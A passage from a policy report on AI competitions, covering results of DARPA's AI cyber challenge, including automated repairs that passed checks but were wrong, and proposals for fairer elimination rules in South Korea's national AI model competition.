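The ability to repair flaws carried over unevenly to real ones. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, 12 of the 18 real flaws in DARPA's challenge were in Java programs and six were in C programs. DARPA's presentation shows that all 11 repairs were in Java.

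Some repairs passed every automatic check but were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general repair tools, experts rejected 38% of one tool's passing repairs and 46% of the other's. About 16% of Team Atlanta's repairs and 21% of Trail of Bits's were also wrong.

DARPA made finalists release their systems as open source, and Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports an extra $1.4 million to help put them into use. The systems cost only about $152 per successful task on average, but they ran on large groups of rented computers. Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers need something that runs cheaply on one machine.

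### Better elimination rules

A ministry could carry scores forward from one round to the next. Suppose one team is really three points better than another, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of five points. The better team will finish behind about 34% of the time in one round, but only 23% of the time on the average of three. But old scores describe old models, so a team that has improved quickly would be at a disadvantage, and a newcomer would have no earlier scores. The ministry could limit this problem by using earlier scores only when the latest ones are too close to separate two teams.

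Alternatively, the ministry could eliminate a team only when the margin is clear. In August, four teams could have shared the chips that three teams now use. Each would have had about 750, roughly as many as in the first half of the year. Keeping Motif would therefore have slowed the others down without requiring more chips. The ministry could also retest close teams within a few weeks. Doubling the number of judges and questions would cut a margin of error of 3.5 points to about 2.5. The ministry would need to limit retests, since the scores of two equally good teams might never clearly differ.

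Letting eliminated teams re-enter would make mistakes less permanent. Before the first cut, a Kakao executive asked the government to make use of eliminated teams' work. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Be the National AI Champion," but Challengers Fear Elimination* reports that the science minister agreed to consider it, and that people in the industry suggested moving staff into other teams or sharing research results. These ideas would save some of the work, but they wouldn't bring back a team that should have won. To make that possible, the ministry could keep a place open in each round for any eliminated team or newcomer that clearly beats the weakest survivor. An eliminated team would still struggle to catch up without government chips, and the extra competition could encourage teams to gamble. Announcing the open place at the start would at least avoid the criticism that followed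 South Korea's late selection.

If a ministry changes the tests between rounds, it should set the rules for those changes in advance. It could announce who will choose the new tests, when they will decide, and how much the scoring weights can change. South Korea's ministry has instead said that it will work out its "moving target" with the competing teams.

An unscored trial would help the ministry find faults in a new test before using it to eliminate anyone. DARPA held three such rounds before its final, using a separate set of problems so that teams could repair their systems without learning about the flaws that would be scored in the final. Three of the seven systems still suffered serious breakdowns in the final.
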